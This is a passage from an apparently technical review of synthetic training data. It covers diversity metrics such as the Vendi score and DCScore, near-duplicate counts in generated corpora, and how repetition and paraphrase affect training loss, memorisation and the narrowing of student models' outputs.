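The simplest way to turn pairwise similarities into one figure for a corpus is to average them, but clusters of copies barely change the average. A corpus of 100 texts with nothing in common has an average dissimilarity of 0.99, counting each text's comparison with itself. A corpus made up of ten copies each of ten such texts still has an average of 0.90. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) found that one model that generates molecules ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity, although its output contained clusters of identical molecules.

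Their own measure, the Vendi score, is an effective number: it gives the number of completely different items that would be equally diverse. It is 100 for the first of these corpora and 10 for the one made of copies. The calculation starts from a table K with the similarity of every pair of texts and ones on the diagonal. Dividing K by the number of texts, n, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>n</sub> add up to one. Each eigenvalue is the share of the sample that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

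VS = exp(−Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> log λ<sub>i</sub>)

The score ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical and one eigenvalue is 1, to n, when they have nothing in common and every eigenvalue is 1/n. The four reviews score 3.2 with ROUGE-L similarities and 2.1 with the illustrative cosines, mainly because the cosines reflect that C is a paraphrase. Friedman and Dieng applied the score to photograph captions, using n-gram overlap. Five captions by different people scored 4.88 on average, while five from a model using beam search, which looks for the most probable sentences, scored about 3.

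*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting called the order to the Vendi score. A low order gives more weight to rare items, and an infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. With the same cosines, the four reviews score 3.6 at order 0.1, 2.1 at order 1 (the original score) and 1.4 at infinite order.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, propose a related measure, DCScore, which treats every text as a category of its own. It turns each row of the similarity table into probabilities,

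P(i, j) = exp(K(i, j)/τ) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(K(i, k)/τ)

and adds up the probabilities P(i, i) that each text falls into its own category. The setting τ determines how small a difference counts. For the four reviews, the score is 1.3 at τ = 1, 2.8 at τ = 0.1 and 4.0 at τ = 0.01. DCScore is often cheaper to compute than the Vendi score. On 64,000 film reviews it took 117 seconds against 449 with one common similarity function, though with plain inner products the Vendi score was faster, at 76 seconds against 112.

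Zhu and colleagues tested the measures by checking whether they rise with the generator's temperature. DCScore, the Vendi score and distinct n-grams all had rank correlations with temperature of at least 0.97, while the correlation for k-means inertia ranged from −0.11 to 0.97. This is an easy test, since even distinct n-grams, the crudest measure, pass it, and a higher temperature also produces more nonsense. Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise would get a high Vendi score.

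A diversity score also doesn't measure how useful a corpus is for training. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, data written without examples in the prompt had a DCScore of 482, and a classifier trained on it reached 89.1% accuracy. Data written with examples had a DCScore of 1,376, but a classifier trained on it reached only 70.1%. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, the score rose for both kinds of data, but accuracy rose by only 1.3 and 3.3 points.

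Effective numbers can also change greatly with the way researchers count. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and another model labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, which suggests a fair amount of variety, but some responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9, while the river's share rose only to 85.1%. Researchers can guard against this by also reporting the share of the most common item.

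### From similarity scores to duplicate counts

The number of near-duplicates found in a corpus depends on the similarity measure and the threshold. With ROUGE-L, none of the four reviews has a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.9, but A and B do at 0.7 or 0.8. With cosine similarity, A and B count as near-duplicates at 0.9, and C does too at 0.8. The number also depends on whether researchers count every text that has a close neighbour, which gives two for A and B, or only the surplus copies, which gives one.

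The threshold matters less when a generator copies itself word for word. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) examined 76,400 strings from model-written medical records and found that 57.8% were unique by exact matching. The share fell only to 56.3% when pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.85 also counted as duplicates. Jaccard similarity is the share of two strings' combined elements that both contain. The paper concludes that most of the redundancy is verbatim repetition, not paraphrase. The near-exact matches support this only in part, because Jaccard similarity, like ROUGE-L, would miss a paraphrase such as review C.

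### Duplicates from GPT-3.5 and earlier models

The best-known duplicate counts come from 2023 and 2024 and describe generators that developers have since replaced. *PROMPT2MODEL* (Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses gpt-3.5-turbo to generate training examples from a written task description, then trains a small model on them. Of 200 question-answering examples, 120 were duplicates. When the system included a random sample of earlier outputs in each new prompt, the number fell to 25. This drop fits the explanation that examples repeat because they are drawn independently, since each new example now depended partly on earlier ones. The paper doesn't define a duplicate, so the two counts can be compared with each other but not with counts from other corpora.

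Another dataset from Viswanathan and colleagues has repetition that a measure of word overlap would probably miss. Of its 5,000 Japanese requests for short programs, 45 asked in different words for the largest number in a list. The student model trained on this dataset scored 13.1 on a measure of character overlap with the correct program, while gpt-3.5-turbo itself scored 37.3. They suggest low diversity as one explanation for the student's lower score, but they also had no student model that already knew both Japanese and programming.

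*Better Synthetic Data by Retrieving and Transforming Existing Datasets* (Gandhi, Gala and colleagues, 2024) describes DataTune, a system meant to avoid repetition by starting from existing data. DataTune searches a public library of more than 75,000 datasets for ones related to the task. A language model then plans how to convert them, and another rewrites each row according to the plan. For a task about describing Python code, for example, DataTune took solutions from a set of programming questions and had a language model write the descriptions.

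Gandhi and colleagues count an example s in a dataset D as unique up to a threshold T if

max<sub>s′ ∈ D, s′ ≠ s</sub> ROUGE-L(s, s′) < T

A text counts as distinct only if its similarity to its nearest neighbour is below the threshold T. T was 0.8 for code, 0.9 for long puzzles about times of day and 0.7 for everything else. By this definition, more than half of the directly generated examples were near-duplicates on three of five tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of hard tests for language models. Transforming existing datasets instead almost eliminated near-duplicates on all three. Because the definition counts both texts in a similar pair, removing the repetition would not necessarily have meant discarding half the data.

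The table shows these three tasks. "Bigrams" is the number of different two-word sequences per example. The last two columns give the scores of a student model, Mistral-7B, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 100 is human expert level.

| Task | Bigrams, official examples | Bigrams, generated | Bigrams, transformed | Score, generated | Score, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing code | 13.2 | 2.5 | 14.9 | 60.8 | 71.2 |
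| Elementary maths | 10.8 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Interpreting indirect answers | 9.9 | 2.7 | 17.8 | 41.9 | 41.9 |

Some of the gain in bigrams comes from length, as the transformed code examples were about two and a half times as long as the generated ones. Near-duplicates largely disappeared from all three datasets, yet only the student trained on code improved. Combining generated and transformed data gave the best average over six tasks, 44.5 against 33.3 for generated data alone, but the combined sets had 6,000 examples instead of 3,000. Gandhi and colleagues did not train the student on human-written examples of the same tasks, so their results do not show how much of the gap between synthetic and human-written data remained.

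Transformation reduced diversity on the other two tasks, medical questions in Russian and time puzzles. For the medical questions, DataTune's plan had the model translate a Russian dataset into English but never translate the results back, so the student trained on text in the wrong language, and its score fell from 54.0 to 48.0. On the time puzzles, the score fell from 2.0 to −2.1, slightly below chance.

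*LaMini-LM* (Wu, Waheed and colleagues, 2023) compared instructions written by gpt-3.5-turbo with ones written by people. By MATTR, with a window of 50 words, the model's instructions were less varied than both the human-written ones and those written by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. But in a two-dimensional plot of embeddings of 50,000 instructions from each source, the model's imitations of P3, a human-written collection, looked slightly more diverse than P3 itself. Wu and colleagues judged this by eye, and such plots can distort distances, so it is weak evidence against the MATTR result.

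One batch of about 270,000 instruction-answer pairs in *LaMini-LM* contained only about 200,000 distinct instructions, so at least a quarter were exact repeats. When the prompts also supplied topics from a list of 3,500 Wikipedia categories, 276,000 of about 280,000 instructions were distinct.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared similar collections after trimming the texts to control for length. Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca, both written by versions of GPT-3, had compression ratios of 6.04 and 3.30. The human-written collections Dolly and Open Assistant had ratios of 2.83 and 2.37. Before trimming, the ratio for Unnatural Instructions was only 4.19, so differences in length had hidden much of its repetition. The gap between the two model-written collections is larger than the gap between Alpaca and either human-written collection, so a single figure for synthetic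 text would hide this variation.

Recent generators still produce many near-duplicates. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) filtered them out with both Jaccard similarity and a BERT-based measure. Matching the size of a human-written dataset often required generating 3 to 25 times as much text, partly because some of the study's generation settings reduced variety.

### Similar meaning in different forms

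Generated texts can agree in meaning and still differ in form. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers to open-ended questions from 18 models on 25 measures. For each measure they computed the average distance between two answers to the same question from one model, the same for two different models, and the distance between randomly chosen answers to any questions. They combined these into

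N = (D<sub>random</sub> − D<sub>different models</sub>) / (D<sub>random</sub> − D<sub>same model</sub>)

N is 1 if two models' answers are as close as two answers from the same model, and 0 if they are no closer than random answers.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| ROUGE-L distance | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
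| BLEU distance | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |

Which model wrote an answer makes a large difference when answers are compared by BLEU, but very little when they are compared by embeddings. The models differed most in how they open and close an answer, with N at about 0.1. A developer who combines several generators will therefore probably get more variety in wording and format than in content.

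Qiu and colleagues also asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers. One pair had a cosine of 0.852, but the raters gave it only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Across all the pairs, the rank correlation with the ratings for meaning was 0.42 for embedding similarity and 0.54 for BLEU. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.14 with the ratings for form, which was not statistically significant. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. On the invented reviews, embeddings looked better than word overlap at measuring similarity of meaning. But real answers to one prompt all share a subject, and a single embedding of the whole text seems too coarse to pick up differences in what they say about it.

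The choice of measure affects conclusions about whether generators are becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used only embeddings and found a significant fall in output diversity over three years of models. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend in embeddings, with the distance between models falling by 10% from 2024 to 2026. But the distance measured sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%, and ROUGE-L and BLEU distances also rose slightly. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly within individual models, 17 showed a model's own answers growing more alike. Synthetic corpora often come from a single generator, so repetition within a model matters more for them than any convergence between models.

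### What a redundancy claim must state

To be credible, a claim about redundancy has to include the measure, the threshold, the size of the corpus, the length of the texts and a human reference. Text length can change which of two corpora ranks as more redundant.

Measured redundancy depends on corpus size, because each text in a larger corpus has more potential neighbours. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) embedded 190 million educational web texts and measured the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour. As the corpus grew, this distance at first shrank along a predictable curve, but beyond a certain size it shrank faster. In a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, the faster decline began at about a tenth of the size at which it began in the web corpus. A near-duplicate rate measured on 3,000 examples therefore can't be assumed to hold for a pretraining corpus.

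The clinical corpus has the same problem. The 76,400 strings, of which 57.8% were unique, were a 2% sample of the generated text. In the full corpus, only 272.6 million of 2.51 billion tokens (11%) were unique. The two shares are not directly comparable because one counts strings and the other counts tokens, but a small sample also misses most copies of any string that recurs only a few times, so it overstates uniqueness.

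A similarity score is hard to interpret without a reference. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a cosine above 0.8, compared with about 1 in 2,000 pairs of answers to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so the models did repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with different prompts suggests.

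Even this comparison uses only model-written answers. People also compare time to a river, so judging how much of the models' repetition is excessive requires human answers to the same prompt. The human baseline has to match the task because some human-made material is itself repetitive. For example, the official examples for DataTune's time puzzles contain only one distinct bigram per example. Reliable human answers are also becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but did not use the answers as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

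## How near-duplicates affect learning and overfitting

The number of near-duplicates in a corpus is not enough to determine how much harm they do. Part of their effect comes from giving repeated text more weight in the average loss that training minimises. The rest depends on how the student model responds to repeated text.

### Copies as weights

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example, and training lowers the average loss over the training set. Suppose the n examples in a corpus fall into groups of identical copies, and group j contains m<sub>j</sub> copies of the text g<sub>j</sub>. The average is then

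(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ(x<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>j</sub> (m<sub>j</sub>/n) ℓ(g<sub>j</sub>)

Training on a dataset with duplicates is the same as training on each distinct text weighted by its number of copies. A film review that appears 250 times counts 250 times as much as one that appears once.

Unequal weights make the average less reliable. If the distinct texts are independent and their losses have variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² Σ<sub>j</sub> (m<sub>j</sub>/n)². An average of N equally weighted texts has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted texts that would make the average just as reliable:

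n<sub>eff</sub> = n² / Σ<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j</sub>²

A corpus of 5,000 reviews might contain ten reviews with 250 copies each and 2,500 reviews that occur once. It has 2,510 distinct reviews, but copies of just ten make up half the corpus. The squared copy counts sum to 10 × 250² + 2,500 = 627,500, and dividing 5,000² by this gives an effective sample size of about 40. For exact copies, this equals the Vendi score at order 2. The original Vendi score, at order 1, would be 316. The figures 2,510, 316 and 40 differ only in how heavily they count the large groups of copies.

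Real generators produce many exact copies. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) reports that only 37% of 700,000 sentences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in Chichewa, a language of south-eastern Africa, were unique. For the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 86% of 530,400 sentences. These percentages barely constrain the effective size, which also depends on how the copies are distributed among the distinct sentences. The older model's output contained 259,000 distinct sentences, so its effective size would be 259,000 if each had the same number of copies, but 2.5 if a single sentence accounted for all the surplus copies.

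The formula assumes that copies are exact and that the groups are independent. Near-duplicates differ a little, which raises the effective size. Different groups may resemble one another, as ten glowing reviews would, which lowers it. The formula also describes how reliable an average is, whereas a flexible model can learn from a rare example even when that example has little weight.

### When the extra weight is right

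Removing copies can make a corpus worse. A developer wants a low loss on the texts the model will process in use, where each text g<sub>j</sub> appears with probability p<sub>j</sub>. If the text's share of the corpus, m<sub>j</sub>/n, is close to p<sub>j</sub>, the weights are already correct. Suppose a shop collects 5,000 customer messages and 250 of them read "Where is my order?". Keeping one copy among 2,510 distinct messages would cut that question's weight from 5% to 0.04%, and a classifier could get it wrong with almost no increase in training loss.

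The effective sample size is misleading in this case because it assumes that the distinct texts are a sample from some wider range and that a second copy adds no information. If the shop's messages are independent draws from what customers write, even the 250th copy of a question adds evidence of how common that question is, so the sample size is the full 5,000 messages.

This defence is weaker for synthetic text, because the number of copies reflects the generator's probabilities and not those of the people it imitates. The name Elias was far more common in Hamilton and Mimno's generated stories than in novels, so it plainly had the wrong weight. Giving every distinct text equal weight isn't right either, since an opinion that one reviewer in 100,000 holds would then count as much as the most common one. Whatever method developers use to remove the surplus, they need some human-written text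 to judge which weights are closer to how often people write such things. Even where a kind of review really is common, 250 different reviews of that kind would normally teach a model more than 250 copies of one.

### Memorised wording and shortcuts

A language model lowers its loss on a text by giving each next token a higher probability. If the text recurs, the model can do this by storing the exact wording, which helps little on other text. In Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, researchers inserted chosen sequences into training data and found that models needed a fair number of repetitions to reproduce one word for word. For a given model size, later and better checkpoints memorised more of the sequences. Sequences with shuffled tokens were harder to memorise, which suggests that models use their general command of language to store specific passages.

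Copies do not have to be exact to have this effect. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) studied passages that writers might hide in their work to detect whether a company had trained a model on it. The researchers used a language model to write 100 such passages, each 100 tokens long, and inserted each passage ten times into one of 100 public-domain books. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and tested whether its loss distinguished these passages from 100 it had never seen. They measured this by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

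| Copies inserted in each book | AUC |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, exact | 0.90 |
| Ten, about 4 tokens replaced in each altered copy | 0.87 |
| Ten, about 32 tokens replaced in each altered copy | 0.68 |

Compared with inserting a passage once, adding copies with four replaced tokens increased memorisation about 90% as much as adding exact copies, and adding copies with 32 replaced tokens increased it about 29% as much. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* gives a figure of 60 to 80% when a tenth of the text differs. The passages were synthetic, but the altered versions were made by swapping individual tokens. A generator's paraphrases also differ in sentence structure, so they may add less to one another's memorisation.

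Repetition can teach a classifier shortcuts, like the stock phrase about a captivating plot, even though the classifier doesn't have to reproduce its training text. According to *SEA-Guard* (2026), which describes safety filters for South-East Asian languages, synthetic safety datasets often contain near-duplicates in which the safe requests are questions and the harmful ones are commands. A student model can then learn to flag commands. To find such cases, the team trained a simple classifier that sees only which words occur, not their order. Examples that it labelled with confidence were likely to contain a shortcut, and dropping them cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. By the weighting argument, repetition makes shortcuts worse because each copy adds to an example's weight in training. A chance link between "captivating" and the label "positive" has a weight of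 0.02% if it occurs in one review out of 5,000, and 5% if 250 of the 5,000 are copies of that review.

### Why capable models may see more duplicates

A paraphrase may count as a copy for one model but not for another. For each document, training computes a gradient, which determines how to change the parameters to lower the loss on that document. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* defines two documents as effective duplicates for a given model if the cosine similarity of their gradients is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

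The researchers made several altered versions of each of 1,000 educational web pages by replacing 5% of the characters, deleting 5% of the words, capitalising every other letter, or translating the page into French, German or Chinese. Then they compared the gradient of each altered page with that of the original. In the weaker models, the gradients for several kinds of altered page were no closer to those of the originals than the gradients of two unrelated English pages were to each other, because they mostly reflected language and capitalisation. In more capable models, the gradients of altered pages were consistently closer to those of the originals. They also became closer during training, and this took fewer steps in larger models.

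The paper builds this into the effective sample size through a quantity ρ, the average similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, once the part common to all documents is removed. Applied to groups of known size, its reasoning gives

n<sub>eff</sub> = n² / (n + ρ Σ<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>j</sub> − 1))

which returns to the earlier formula when ρ is 1. Suppose the ten large groups in the film-review corpus consist of paraphrases instead of exact copies.

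| ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,230 |
| 0.1 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 79 |
| 1 | 40 |

The same 5,000 reviews could thus give far less information to a model with a ρ of 0.5 than to one with a ρ of 0.1. Generating more text doesn't help much, because if a generator draws from K equally common meanings, the effective size levels off near K/ρ. With 10,000 meanings and a ρ of 0.5, the effective size would never exceed about 20,000, however much text the generator produced.

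To test the effect on training, the researchers trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on pages drawn at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million distinct pages. Small models did about as well as usual even with a small pool. The loss of larger models rose increasingly far above that of models trained with almost no repeats, so a pilot run on small models could hide the problem. The relative increase in loss followed

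ΔL/L ≈ a C<sup>β</sup> K<sup>−γ</sup>

where C is computing power, K is the size of the pool, and a, β and γ are fitted constants. Predictions from this formula were off by 0.77% on average. The error was only slightly larger, 0.90%, when the researchers estimated K from the cosine similarity between each page and its nearest neighbour, a figure that a developer can measure on any corpus.

But this training experiment doesn't test the claim about capability, because it used exact copies, which are duplicates for a model of any size. The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to recognise paraphrases. The larger models also trained on more text from the same pool, so each page was repeated more often. The gradient measurements make it plausible that paraphrases act more like copies in a stronger model, but they don't show how much this harms performance.

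### The price of repeated human text

Processing a copy takes as much compute as processing a new text, so repetition wastes compute even when it does no other harm. The first studies of its effects, from 2021 to 2023, used human-written text, and their results seemed to conflict. Lee and colleagues found that removing duplicates made training more efficient. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating a small part of the data many times could damage a model, while Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes through a whole corpus were nearly as good as fresh text. Xue and colleagues reported that larger models suffered more from repetition.

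Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, revisited the case where only a small part of the training data is repeated. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. 90% of the training tokens came from pages that occurred once, and 10% came from a smaller pool of pages repeated R times. Raising R therefore shrank the pool without changing the total amount of repeated text.

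The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats (R). The worst case was about 1,400 repeats of a pool of 50,000 tokens for the 34-million-parameter model, and about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the 344-million-parameter model. At the worst setting for each model and training length, the loss on unseen pages was 1.0 to 4.2% higher than without repetition. Because loss falls so slowly with added compute, these increases represent a large waste. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the smallest model at its worst setting had the same loss as a repeat-free run with 19% less compute, and the largest model had the same loss as one with 33% less. These compute figures are rough because they rest on a curve fitted to six models and on one run per setting. The peak at intermediate repeat counts is better supported, since it appeared at every model size.

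The effective sample size predicts this damage badly. If a tenth of the tokens come from a pool with R copies of each page, the formula reduces the corpus to 1/(0.9 + 0.1R) of its size. At 155 repeats that is 6%, yet the largest model did as well as a repeat-free run with two-thirds of the compute. The formula also predicts that the damage keeps growing with R, but it shrank past the peak. The figure of 40 for the film-review corpus is therefore probably much too pessimistic as a guide to what a student model would learn from it.

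Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduce the peak in a simple linear model that is given only some of the features that determine the right answer. The model attributes the influence of the hidden features to the visible ones, and these errors average out over independent examples. The r copies of one example all share their hidden features, so their errors add up. As in the weighting argument, the copies contribute r times as much to the fit but r² times as much to the variance of the error. When the repeated group contains very few distinct examples, however, the model can fit it exactly with a small part of its capacity and leave the rest unaffected. The worst case is a group with enough copies to increase the error noticeably and too many distinct examples to fit with a small part of the model's capacity.

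Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, studied repetition of a whole corpus. They trained models on web text for 1 to 16 passes and worked out how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss in a single pass. If a corpus has U distinct tokens, a run processes D tokens in all, and U<sub>eq</sub> fresh tokens would have matched it, the average value of a repeated token is

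η = (U<sub>eq</sub> − U) / (D − U)

A token in the second pass was as useful as 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average usefulness of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it used 300.

Their results also explain why earlier researchers disagreed about model size. When every model trained on the same billion distinct tokens, the number of passes that gave the lowest loss fell from 15.3 for a model of 127 million parameters to 3.6 for one of 2 billion. When the distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. The cost of repetition depended mainly on

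z = (R − 1)N/U

where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. A larger model thus pays more for repetition if it has to use the same corpus. Larger models can also lose less in one sense and more in another. With a training budget of 20 tokens per parameter, repeating half of it eight times raised the loss by a third less at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that damage grew with size, but they looked at the worst repeat count for each model and measured the damage in compute.

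Loss also depends on how the repeats are distributed across the tokens and, much more, on the order in which the model sees them. Chai and Xiong compared two runs with the same number of distinct tokens and the same number of repeats. One repeated half its tokens twice and the other repeated a third of them four times. The second had a slightly higher loss, by 0.004 bits per byte (the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text). Showing the model each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The average-loss formula ignores order, so it does not account for this increase. A developer who generates a corpus one prompt at a time should shuffle it before training.

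Consecutive replay also almost closed the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on unseen text, even though the loss on unseen text had risen. Researchers often take a small gap as a sign that a model has not overfitted.

Repetition does more harm with some kinds of text than with others. Chai and Xiong found that it raised loss more for sources with more predictable word frequencies. After 16 passes, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), replacing fresh tokens with repeated ones did fairly little harm for maths text, but results for Wikipedia text worsened sharply beyond two repeats. If predictability is the cause, repetitive synthetic text may lead to overfitting after fewer passes than varied human prose. This is a guess, since neither comparison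 included model-generated text.

### From repeated pages to model-written paraphrases

Chai and Xiong tested something close to near-duplicates using human text. They split the same words into different tokens on different passes, so a repeated page never produced quite the same token sequence. This raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte at four passes but lowered it by 0.154 at 16. Even superficial variation can therefore reduce the harm from heavy repetition, although it did not remove all of it.

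Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extended the question to synthetic text. They trained student models of 14 to 600 million parameters on a corpus of mostly human-written text and added either further passes through it or paraphrases of it. A small generator, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document as questions, maths or encyclopedia text, lists of frequently asked questions, or tables. The researchers fitted the loss to

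L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/(D + ηD′)<sup>β</sup>

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of original tokens and D′ the number of added ones. Here η is the value of an added token relative to a fresh one, and the other symbols are fitted constants.

As the researchers added more tokens, their total value levelled off at a ceiling. The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of the original corpus, calculated from the researchers' fitted constants for 20 original tokens per parameter.

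| Parameters in the student model | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 | 18 |
| 190 million | 6 | 3 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |

Small students did better with paraphrases than with exact copies, but larger students did worse. An unlimited supply of paraphrases helped the largest student less than adding fresh text equal in size to the original corpus. This is consistent with more capable models treating paraphrases as duplicates, but that wouldn't explain why paraphrases did worse than exact copies. The quality of the paraphrases is a more likely reason. A generator with 1.7 billion parameters makes mistakes and drops details, and the students were tested on ordinary documents, not tables and lists of questions. The experiment varied redundancy, accuracy and format together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of near-duplication.

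Chai and Xiong also object that, because η cannot fall below zero, the equation implies that repeats can never leave a model worse off than a single pass. In their experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass ended up worse. Chai and Xiong also disagree with Qin and colleagues on a basic trend. Qin and colleagues find that repeated tokens lose value as the number of original tokens per parameter grows, whereas Chai and Xiong find that they gain value as the total training budget per parameter grows. Chai and Xiong take the value of a repeat from measured runs and argue that small errors in a fitted curve can produce large errors in η. Their criticism concerns repeated tokens, but it applies equally to the ceilings for paraphrases, which come from the same kind of fit. Qin and colleagues also estimate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at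 7 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of any model they trained.

The upper limits for paraphrased web pages may also be too high for a corpus such as the film reviews, which a model generated without taking content from human-written originals.

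## How synthetic training data narrows a model's outputs

Repetition in a training corpus affects both how well a student model learns and what it generates. The student can pick up the generator's narrow range of outputs along with its knowledge. If that student then generates the corpus for the next model, the loss of diversity can compound.

### One round of fine-tuning

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared student models trained on answers written by humans, by a single model and by four models. They used Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions and tasks with human-written answers, and set aside a tenth of it for testing. For the single-source corpus, a Llama 3.1 model answered all the remaining questions. For the multi-source corpus, four models from different developers each answered a quarter of them. The students were post-trained Llama 3.1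 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The generated answers drew on a smaller vocabulary than the human ones. As a text grows, its vocabulary follows a pattern known as Heaps' law,

V(n) = K n<sup>β</sup>

where V(n) is the number of different words in the first n tokens, and K and β are fitted constants. For the human answers K was 12.5 and β was 0.618. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama they were 21.2 and 0.551. With these values, the model's answers contain slightly more different words in the first 1,000 tokens (about 960 against 890) but far fewer in the first million (about 43,000 against 64,000). All 12 generators had a lower β than the human writers. Length probably accounts for part of the gap. Llama's answers were about three times as long, so a million tokens of them cover only a third as many questions.

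To see what the students had learned, Schaffelder and Gatt measured perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>))

A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4 on them, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. The table gives average perplexity on the human answers held back for testing. The generators were roughly the same size as the student, so with a single source each student learned from its own answers.

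| Fine-tuning data | 8-billion student | 70-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One model's answers | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Four models' answers | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| Human answers | 4.34 | 3.68 |

When each student model was trained on its own answers, the smaller one got worse at predicting human text and the larger one stayed about the same. Training on answers from four models gave the smaller student 36% of the improvement it got from human answers, and gave the larger student 67%.

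A model has little to learn from its own text because it already predicts that text almost perfectly. Before fine-tuning, the smaller Llama had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on other small models' answers and 7.04 on human answers.

However, the comparison favours the human-written baseline, since the test answers come from the same collection and share its short, plain style. Some of the gap therefore reflects a closer fit to Dolly rather than to human writing in general. Schaffelder and Gatt also note that their four generators differ in style and post-training, so the benefit may not come from variety alone.

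The students' own writing changed less. On a scale where 100 means no shared word sequences between answers, the larger student scored 58.4 before fine-tuning, 55.1 after training on one model's answers, 58.9 after training on four models' answers and 61.5 after training on human answers. For the smaller student, every kind of fine-tuning lowered the score, and human answers lowered it most, from 55.1 to 52.1. These scores come from samples of only 100 answers. Diversity of meaning barely differed among the students. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that training on one model's text makes a student worse at predicting human writing than that one round of such training narrows the student's own writing.

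### Style learned as part of the task

Training does not distinguish features of the task from habits of the generator. It lowers the average loss per token, and learning a feature that recurs in every example reduces the loss on all of them. For example, a student that learns to expect "Good luck!" at the end of the K2 Team's programming exercises predicts that corpus better, although the phrase has nothing to do with programming. Similarly, a student trained on the generated Dolly answers learns to write about 240 tokens where people wrote about 80. Mixing generators makes each one's habits less useful for predicting the next token but preserves the link between question and answer, which may be why the multi-source students did better.

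In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such learning inside the student. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material. Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that all contained the same false claims, for example about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning material and compared their activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They then averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

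Fine-tuning affected more than how the model handles cakes, since the average difference on unrelated text also contained information about cakes. When the researchers added this difference to the cake model's activations during a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method. They also gave a GPT-5 agent this kind of evidence and let it send each pair of models five prompts. It identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the evidence did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

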